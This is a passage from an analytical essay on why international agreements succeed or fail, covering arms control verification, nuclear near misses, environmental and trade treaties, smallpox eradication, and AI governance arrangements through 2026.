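| Yes | Irrelevant | Agreement without inspectors | Battleships, 1922; long-range missiles, 1972 |
| No | Little | Agreement with inspectors | Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |
| No | A lot | No agreement | Armies and air forces between the wars; Iraq, 1991–2003 |

Coe and Vaynman's own model covers many periods, and in each one a secret weapons programme may succeed, fail unnoticed or be detected. An agreement needs a higher chance of detection if a state can arm quickly or if a few hidden weapons would matter a great deal. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to verify than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters less to a country that already faces a hundred. Detection is harder when a weapon resembles something civilian.

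The model implies that if inspectors gave away nothing of military value, rivals could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that caught its rival arming could respond just as it would have without an agreement, and both would have saved money in the meantime. This assumes that an agreement doesn't slow the response. A country that closes its factories and loses its weapons designers under an agreement may need years to catch up, which gives it a reason to refuse one even if inspections are perfect.

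### Battleships, palaces and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. By contrast, a country with conscription could quickly expand its army, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

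Inspectors could have checked such limits, as the Allies had shown in Germany after 1918. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low and did not want anyone to find out. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", especially to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany. France would not accept limits without inspections, so there was no agreement.

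Coe and Vaynman's most disturbing case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the security office that had hidden the earlier programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to him.

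Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. Their evidence explains very well why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty. It is less persuasive about the war, since some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons and might have invaded even after perfect inspections.

During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither needed to admit inspectors.

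The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a better test, because the countries and weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. The missiles it covered travelled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

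In the second round, from 1985, the Americans proposed monitoring only one missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that their generals' objections were meant more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors on both sides' territory.

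The Soviet leadership had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on the arms race and might have accepted terms that his predecessors would have refused. But the two sides kept arguing about inspections after they had settled the numbers, which suggests that the trade-off was a real obstacle. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

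Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused 40% of arming.

### Do rivals want the same thing?

Other scholars think the main obstacles arise before anyone discusses inspectors. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries agree to negotiate at all. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the status quo. That claim is hard to reconcile with the missiles that both superpowers destroyed under their 1987 treaty.

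States have also wanted different things from the same treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds all three behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from other countries. The NPT fits this description, since it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

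Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement that locks in its lead. But the weaker side has to accept that lead, and it may believe it can close the gap. Their theory is better at explaining which weapons rivals manage to limit than when rivals are willing to talk.

### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused might have a veto.

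The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but after signing it secretly expanded its own weapons programme and violated the convention for almost two decades. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military cause.

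Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. If that was right, the proposal met neither of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, and inspectors would have had to enter drug companies that guard their methods closely. The convention has 190 members, but according to SIPRI, procedural disputes again blocked agreement in 2025 on strengthening it.

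The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the factories. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show that it is complying. By 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

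A state may not declare all its chemical weapons, as Syria's case shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Outsiders believed that inspectors had overseen the end of its programme by 2016. OPCW investigators later found that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN-backed inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for an attack. Baruch had wanted to prevent this kind of veto, and inspection did not make up for it. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's has promised to help dismantle what remains.

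The inspectorate is probably one reason the chemical ban has worked better than the biological one, but the comparison is not a fair test. An army needs tons of a chemical agent, which are easier to find than a few vials of bacteria. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the states with the largest stockpiles already wanted to get rid of them. And the biological programmes that stayed hidden are missing from the record.

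### Nuclear limits after New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war with Ukraine.

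*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of an informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that President Trump let New START lapse without trying to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits. Trump's government wants an agreement that includes China. At the start of December there were no negotiations.

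China refuses to join nuclear arms control with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 China had 620 warheads, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. Adding a third party also makes it harder to agree on limits. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on matching the United States, no limits could satisfy both unless China had no warheads.

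The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

The expiry of New START is evidence against explaining arms control by inspection alone. Both countries had agreed on inspections they could accept and had used them for nine years, but they were no longer willing to renew the arrangement.

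The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026. The total was still falling, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that about 9,745 warheads were available for use, roughly 130 more than the previous year's estimate.

The NPT is also under strain. Its members review it at a conference about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on wording directed at Iran, which Iran refused to accept. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm.

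Iran had already complained about attacks on its nuclear sites when, in June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed plants that the IAEA had been monitoring. SIPRI reports that the bombing ended continuous monitoring in Iran. Coe and Vaynman wrote in 2019 that Iran was more willing to open civilian plants than military bases, where inspectors might learn things useful for an attack. Inspections may not have contributed to the bombing, but it gave other governments a reason to fear that opening a site to inspectors will not protect it.

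### Near misses

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though there have been several close calls. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Several safety devices on one bomb failed, and a single switch may have prevented an explosion.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

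In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and reported a false alarm.

In each incident, something failed but a safeguard worked, so people draw opposite conclusions from them. If there were ten such incidents and each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten was about 35%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it was about 90%, so the absence of nuclear war is consistent with either level of risk.

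### What survival since 1945 shows

In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) presented the dispute over the nuclear record as an imagined conversation. He leaned towards the view that the record is one of near misses and recklessness. One of his examples is the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to allow retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. His imagined opponent answers that stories can be exaggerated and that the clearest evidence is that nuclear weapons have killed no one in war since 1945. Shlegeris thought this disagreement helped explain why some of his colleagues put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10% and others at 40–80%.

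Shlegeris admits that in 1945 he might have given the peaceful outcome only a 30% chance. But he thinks that optimists would have given various reckless acts a 5% chance, while he would have given them 30%. If an optimist had put the chance of peace at 90%, the outcome would favour the optimist by three to one, while each reckless act would favour Shlegeris by six to one. Two such acts would more than outweigh the outcome if they were independent, but they probably weren't, since a government that takes one such risk is more likely to take another.

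David Manheim objected in a comment that Shlegeris had left out the bets he would have lost. Governments agreed on the NPT and the SALT treaties and set up international inspections. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, Libya its programme, and several former Soviet republics the weapons left on their territory. Somebody who bet every year against any such step would have won in many years, but not all. The correction is fair because a list of reckless acts chosen in hindsight is no more representative than a list of treaties.

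Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely accepts the opponent's side of the conversation. He argues that the absence of very large disasters suggests that some "filter" prevents them, even if nobody can say what it is. He applies this mainly to accidents, which almost everybody wants to avoid, rather than to deliberate conflict, because the Second World War killed about 2% of humanity. He said he would think the filter much weaker if covid-19 turned out to have come from a failure of laboratory safety. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization found the evidence on the origins of covid-19 inconclusive.

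Shah's distinction is useful, but the nuclear cases do not fit neatly on either side of it. The 1962 submarine incident was nearly an accident, and it was possible only because two governments were already close to war.

A further problem is that nobody would be alive to study a disaster that killed everyone. Lukas Finnveden illustrated this survivorship problem with invented numbers in the comments on Shlegeris's post. His example assumes that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling a dangerous technology.

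| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Incompetent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Full survival is seven times as likely if humanity is competent, so on a simple calculation it raises the chance of competence from 50% to 87.5%. Alternatively, one can ask what people who are alive should expect to see. If humanity is competent, nearly 99% of them live in a world that escaped disaster. If it is incompetent, about 91% still do, because the worst disasters leave no survivors. On this reasoning, seeing an intact world raises the chance of competence only to 52%.

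Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right, and Finnveden is sceptical of the second because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to count as an observer. Shah's reply avoids that dispute, because a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors who would have known about it. If every disaster in the table killed 10% of people instead, the second method would give 87%, almost the same as the first. Survivorship therefore matters a great deal for dangers that would kill nearly everyone but very little for smaller ones.

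Even a correct estimate of past competence may not apply to the next danger. In a simple model, humanity's capacity to coordinate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and humanity survives any danger that requires less than its capacity. Before 1945, it would have had a 40% chance of surviving a danger that required 60. If nuclear weapons required 40, surviving them rules out every lower capacity and raises that chance to 67%. If they required only 10, the chance rises to 44%. In this model, survival is more reassuring if nuclear weapons were hard to manage. But the model leaves out luck, and both figures are too high if the world came through 1962 or 1983 partly because the right officer happened to be on duty.

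## Trade, environmental and health agreements since 1945

No world government exists to make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving. In an arms race between two powers, each can at least threaten to resume arming. But more than 190 countries share the atmosphere, and any of them can enjoy cleaner air while leaving the others to pay for it. An agreement on such a problem has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and that the members would want to carry out any punishment they threaten.

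### Why four countries cooperate and the rest do not

The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s how severely this limits cooperation. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad 2014) sets out a simple version of the model. Countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and every other country does what is best for itself.

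Suppose a country can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5, and each cut benefits every country by 1, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If three countries signed an agreement, they would not cut either, because each cut would cost 3.5 and bring the three of them only 3 in total. If four sign, each cut brings them 4 in total, so all four cut and each gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.

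| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

None of the four countries wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting. In a group of five, a country that leaves still benefits from the other four's cuts without making its own. Any larger group therefore shrinks to four members, however many countries exist. If there are 190, the four members gain a total of 2 and the 186 outsiders gain a total of 744. If all 190 made the cut, they would gain a total of 35,435, so the stable agreement achieves about 2% of the possible gain.

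The stable agreement is always the smallest group that gains by cutting. If a cut cost 99.5, a hundred countries would join and achieve about half of the possible gain, but the possible gain would be only half as large. So large agreements are easiest to form where they matter least. More complicated versions of the model give similar results. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites one by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis in which no more than four countries ever join.

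Repeated interaction helps less in pollution agreements than it does between two traders, because members who stop cutting emissions to punish a free rider also suffer from the extra pollution. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) argues that they would rather forgive the free rider and renegotiate, so their threat to punish isn't credible. Kolstad notes that other theorists have designed punishments that could sustain full cooperation if countries were patient enough.

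Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that environmental agreements have 25 members on average. Barrett's explanation is that governments often get every country to join by requiring little of them. Governments have a good record of keeping such promises, but this may be only because they promised what they would have done anyway.

Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation. Treaties usually limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. Under a short treaty, countries invest little, because a country that has built many wind farms can expect its partners to demand larger cuts from it in the next round. If an important country stays out, the others will sign only a short treaty and wait for it to come back. The absent country then loses the investments that a long treaty would have encouraged, so it may do better to join. It has this incentive only if the others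 expect it to return.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Every country eventually joined, contrary to what Barrett's basic model predicts.

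The negotiators changed the payoffs by restricting trade in CFCs between members and outsiders. Suppose that there are 190 countries, that joining costs a country 2.5 as before, and that the restrictions cost it 0.1 for each country with which its trade is restricted. If 50 others have joined, staying out costs 5 and joining costs 2.5 + 13.9 = 16.4. If 150 others have joined, staying out costs 15 and joining costs 2.5 + 3.9 = 6.4. Beyond the tipping point of 107 others, every country wants to join.

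This turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem, which the treaty also addressed by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites research by Ulrich Wagner which found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify.

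Threats to restrict trade are often not credible because the restrictions would hurt both sides. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because members feared that CFC factories would move to countries outside the treaty. Blocking imports from those countries protected the members' own cuts. When Russia later threatened to break the rules, the other members deterred it by hinting that they would restrict its trade. The restrictions probably violated the trade rules of the time, but no government complained.

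Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. In London in 1990, the treaty's members gave them more time and created a Multilateral Fund to help pay for substitutes. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced this fund and rules for sharing the new technology. Barrett points out that payments shift the free-rider problem to the rich countries, each of which would like the others to pay. But the payments made it fairer to threaten poor countries with trade restrictions.

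The Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest, but its members tightened them at regular meetings. Jehn (2026) considers these meetings essential to the treaty's success because they let governments revise their aims as evidence and technology improved. A large majority could tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covered, and the change bound every member without new ratification. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the members agreed in London to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000. Such steps were realistic because companies had substitutes for some uses and were developing more.

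Scientists can also check compliance from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

### Science, American policy and DuPont

Governments began to act before the science was settled. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs might destroy ozone, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in non-essential spray cans, according to a study for the OECD. British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers did not confirm that CFCs had caused it until after the Montreal negotiations had ended. The hole increased public concern, and the later proof helps explain why governments went so much further in London. Cooper's argument about cholera, that agreement has to wait for scientific consensus, doesn't fit the original treaty well.

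American policy explains more of the timing. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimate covered more than a century, so the exact figure means little, but costs would have had to be many times higher to outweigh the benefits. The United States therefore had reason to act alone and was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Members of Congress also threatened to restrict imports from countries that did nothing.

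DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation in the 1970s. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986, with American rules likely again, it came out in favour of international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. It also stood to profit from selling more expensive substitutes. But it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The order of events suggests that the prospect of regulation changed DuPont's interests more than the reverse. Its change of position still made agreement easier, since it removed a powerful opponent and made substitutes look practical.

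### The Kyoto Protocol

Ten years later, governments tried to repeat this success with greenhouse gases. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and poorer countries, including China, had no binding targets. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

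Barrett blames the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators for setting the targets first and giving little thought to enforcement. Under rules they added later, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30% of that shortfall. It could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period or by leaving the treaty.

Copying the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions in a climate treaty would have been difficult. CFCs were a small group of chemicals made by a few companies, whereas making almost anything releases greenhouse gases. A customs officer cannot look at a steel beam and tell how much coal was used to make it. Cutting emissions also affected every country's energy supply, and the American government did not think acting alone was worth the cost. A better-designed treaty might therefore have had stronger penalties and fewer members.

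Fear of a catastrophe could make agreement easier if everyone knew the threshold that would trigger it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) discusses an experiment with groups of six students, in which each student received €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed at least €120 in total, its members kept the money they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. The students could not talk to each other, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

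Barrett argues that a treaty could have saved the other groups. If all six members sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one drops out, the other five can agree to pay €84 between them, which leaves the group €36 short. The one who dropped out can pay the €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Both options are worth less than the €20 he would have kept by signing.

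This reasoning holds only if the players know the target. If it could be anywhere between €60 and €180, an extra euro only slightly improves the group's chances, and each player is again tempted to let others contribute. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the threshold usually destroys cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference.

Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that negotiations on plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025 after twelve days without progress on the text.

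### Reciprocity in trade

Barrett and Dannenberg explain why trade is an easier subject for agreement than pollution. If one country raises its tariffs (taxes on imports) against another, the other can raise its own tariffs against that country alone. A trade agreement among 166 countries thus resembles 13,695 separate two-player games, in which each side can punish the other directly. Countries cannot punish a polluter this way, because they cannot withhold clean air from it alone.

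In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over and extended the agreement in 1995, now has 166 members. Governments bargain by offering each other tariff cuts of similar value, and a cut for one member normally has to apply to all.

If a member thinks another has broken the rules, the two must first try to settle the matter themselves. If that fails, a panel of experts decides. Under GATT, the losing country could block the panel's report. Since 1995, a report has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it or one side appeals. The WTO cannot fine anyone. If the loser doesn't change its policy, the winner can get permission to retaliate, but only in proportion to the harm it suffered. This limit helps keep a dispute over one product, such as steel, from growing into a wider trade war.

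Governments have considered using trade to enforce other agreements, and some proposals for AI treaties include trade penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea with groups of players who could make cooperation on trade depend on contributing to a public good. Groups tried this link less often when a majority had to approve it than when any one player could impose it, but they coordinated more successfully and earned more overall. In their model, success is harder when outsiders can retaliate. This is a serious problem because large countries usually respond to punitive tariffs with tariffs of their own.

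### Did GATT and the WTO increase trade?

In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose reported that members of GATT and the WTO traded no more with each other than one would expect from their size, distance apart and other features. According to the review *Do we really know that the WTO increases trade?*, he also found that countries often opened their markets only years after joining. By contrast, the special low tariffs that rich countries gave poorer ones had roughly doubled trade.

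Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied in 2007 that Rose had counted many participants in GATT as outsiders. Colonies and newly independent states often had rights and duties under the agreement without being formal members. If participants trade 120 units on average and true outsiders trade 100, the real effect is 20%. But if half of the countries counted as outsiders are really participants, the outsiders' average rises to 110 and the effect appears to be only 9%. After correcting the groups, Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz found that GATT had substantially increased trade.

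Researchers have continued the argument with better statistical methods. *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?* finds, as Rose did, that joining had no positive effect on trade, whereas regional trade agreements and shared currencies did. But *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) finds large positive effects in data on 186 countries from 1980 to 2016.

Larch and colleagues also count what countries sell at home. Suppose a country buys 80 units of goods from its own producers, 10 from members and 10 from outsiders. It joins, lowers its tariffs for everybody, and now buys 60 units at home and 20 each from members and outsiders. Comparing its imports from the two groups shows no effect of membership, although its total imports have doubled. Counting domestic sales captures this increase, which is a good reason to prefer the newer estimate. But it is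 then important to separate the effect of membership from everything else that made foreign goods cheaper in those years, including container shipping. Countries also chose when to join, and may have joined when they were about to open their markets anyway.

### The missing appeals judges

The WTO's Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, used to hear appeals against panel reports. New appointments require every member's consent, and the United States has withheld its consent for years. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, but the appeal cannot be heard, so the dispute remains unresolved.

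On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States blocked the proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the body's judges invented obligations that members never accepted, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. At the same meeting, it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on extra US duties of 25% and 12.5% on many Brazilian goods. A member can block such a request only once, so Brazil can obtain a panel by asking again, but the United States could still appeal the panel's ruling.

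Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. This preserves the system for those that want it, but the United States does not take part. Without judges, countries can still retaliate, but they have to decide for themselves who broke the rules, and each side may regard its own tariffs as the justified response.

### Smallpox and the weakest link

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught its more severe form. Countries could all stop vaccinating only once every country had eliminated the disease, because travellers could carry the virus back from any place where it survived. In 1967 it was still endemic in about 31 countries. If each had an independent 95% chance of eliminating it, the chance that all of them would succeed was only 20%. Raising each country's chance to 99% would raise the overall chance to 73%. Extra money was therefore best spent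 in the countries most likely to fail.

Those countries could not always afford the work or did not see it as urgent. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where famine was a far greater problem than the mild form of smallpox circulating there. Rich countries stood to save a great deal on vaccination, but each had a reason to let others pay. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* describes this free-riding among donors as a major reason the campaign nearly failed.

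Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox in May 1958, at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Minneapolis. Manela notes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that this was the first Soviet delegation since the WHO's founding ten years earlier, and links the visit to Nikita Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence with the West. A vaccine that did not need refrigeration had recently made eradication practical.

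For years the smallpox campaign had little money or staff, because the WHO was concentrating on its malaria programme, which the United States supported. Bunk, a history site, explains that the malaria campaign was failing by the mid-1960s, while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show his commitment to international cooperation. American health officials had offered to tackle smallpox along with measles, expecting the government to refuse, but the White House accepted. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the head of the WHO feared an embarrassing failure but could not ignore the organization's two most powerful members.

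The American doctor Donald Henderson led the expanded campaign against smallpox from 1967. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts. Health workers found new cases and vaccinated the people around them, so they did not have to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

The United States and the Soviet Union each had their own political reasons to help eradicate smallpox, and neither had to reveal military secrets to do so. The virus was also an unusually easy target because it had no animal host and its rash made cases easy to recognise. Cooperating on smallpox did not make the two rivals trust each other more generally, and the Soviet Union was developing the virus as a weapon while it donated vaccine to the campaign.

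### Do treaties work in general?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to answer this by gathering all the quantitative studies they could find of treaties among more than two countries. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. They had already listed comparisons they would make, including by subject and by type of enforcement, in a published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. This left them less room to choose convenient comparisons afterwards.

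Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that successful treaties work largely by changing what governments regard as normal behaviour. Trade treaties have other advantages, since each member gains directly and can retaliate against members that cheat.

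Enforcement was the only treaty design feature within negotiators' control that seemed to help. According to the team's own summary, Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

These results warrant caution. To compare studies of different subjects, the team converted their findings to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If one study finds that a trade agreement raised trade by 5%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, its Z-statistic is 10. If another finds that an environmental treaty cut pollution by 30%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, its Z-statistic is only 1.5, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The environmental treaty may still have done far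 more good. Trade researchers have records of thousands of pairs of countries over decades, so their estimates are often more precise. The team acknowledges that researchers may have studied some subjects too little to detect benefits.

Comparing members with outsiders can also hide a treaty's success. Once the largest markets had agreed to give up CFCs, even manufacturers in countries that had not yet joined had reason to switch to substitutes. A study that compared the two groups would find a small difference because the treaty had changed both. Such a comparison can also overstate a treaty's effect if the governments that joined were planning to change their policies anyway.

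The finding about enforcement has a similar weakness. Governments accept penalties most readily when they expect to comply, so treaties with penalties might have done better than others even if the penalties had been left out. The smallpox campaign succeeded without penalties because every country wanted the result and the main obstacle was paying for it. Where countries gain by letting others do the work, as with cutting greenhouse gases, Barrett's model gives a stronger reason to insist on enforcement than the statistics do.

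## AI governance from 2023 to December 2026

Governments began to treat the most capable AI systems as an international problem in 2023, the year after ChatGPT showed the public what such systems could do. They have since held four summits, linked their testing institutes, set up two UN bodies and signed a treaty founding a new organization in Shanghai. Most of these steps create no obligations. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, calls the international response "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding".

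| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they have to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Nothing binding | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Share methods and test models together | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Report on the evidence; meet once a year | Nothing to check |
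| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries | Cooperate on standards and access to AI | Its stated functions include no inspections |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Follow binding rules on safety and transparency | EU and national regulators, who can impose fines |
| US–China understandings | Two governments | Keep a channel open for AI incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions | No method announced |
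| Talks on autonomous weapons | Governments at a UN arms conference | Draft rules within two years | Nothing to check yet |
| Company commitments | Companies that choose to sign | Follow safety policies they write themselves | Mostly the companies |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both the United States and China signed, so each knew that the other had publicly accepted the danger. The declaration did not limit what anyone could build.

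At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies naming the level of risk each considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own level and decides whether its models have reached it, so a cautious company can lose business to one that sets a looser limit.

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it was more a trade show for AI than a forum for managing it. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and gave more attention to spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries.

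*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds three recurring ideas in the texts that governments agree on at international meetings: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. Governments that assume AI's spread is inevitable can discuss how to manage it but will find it hard to discuss slowing it down. In 2019, Wei Dai worried that the world might have to agree to slow AI down.

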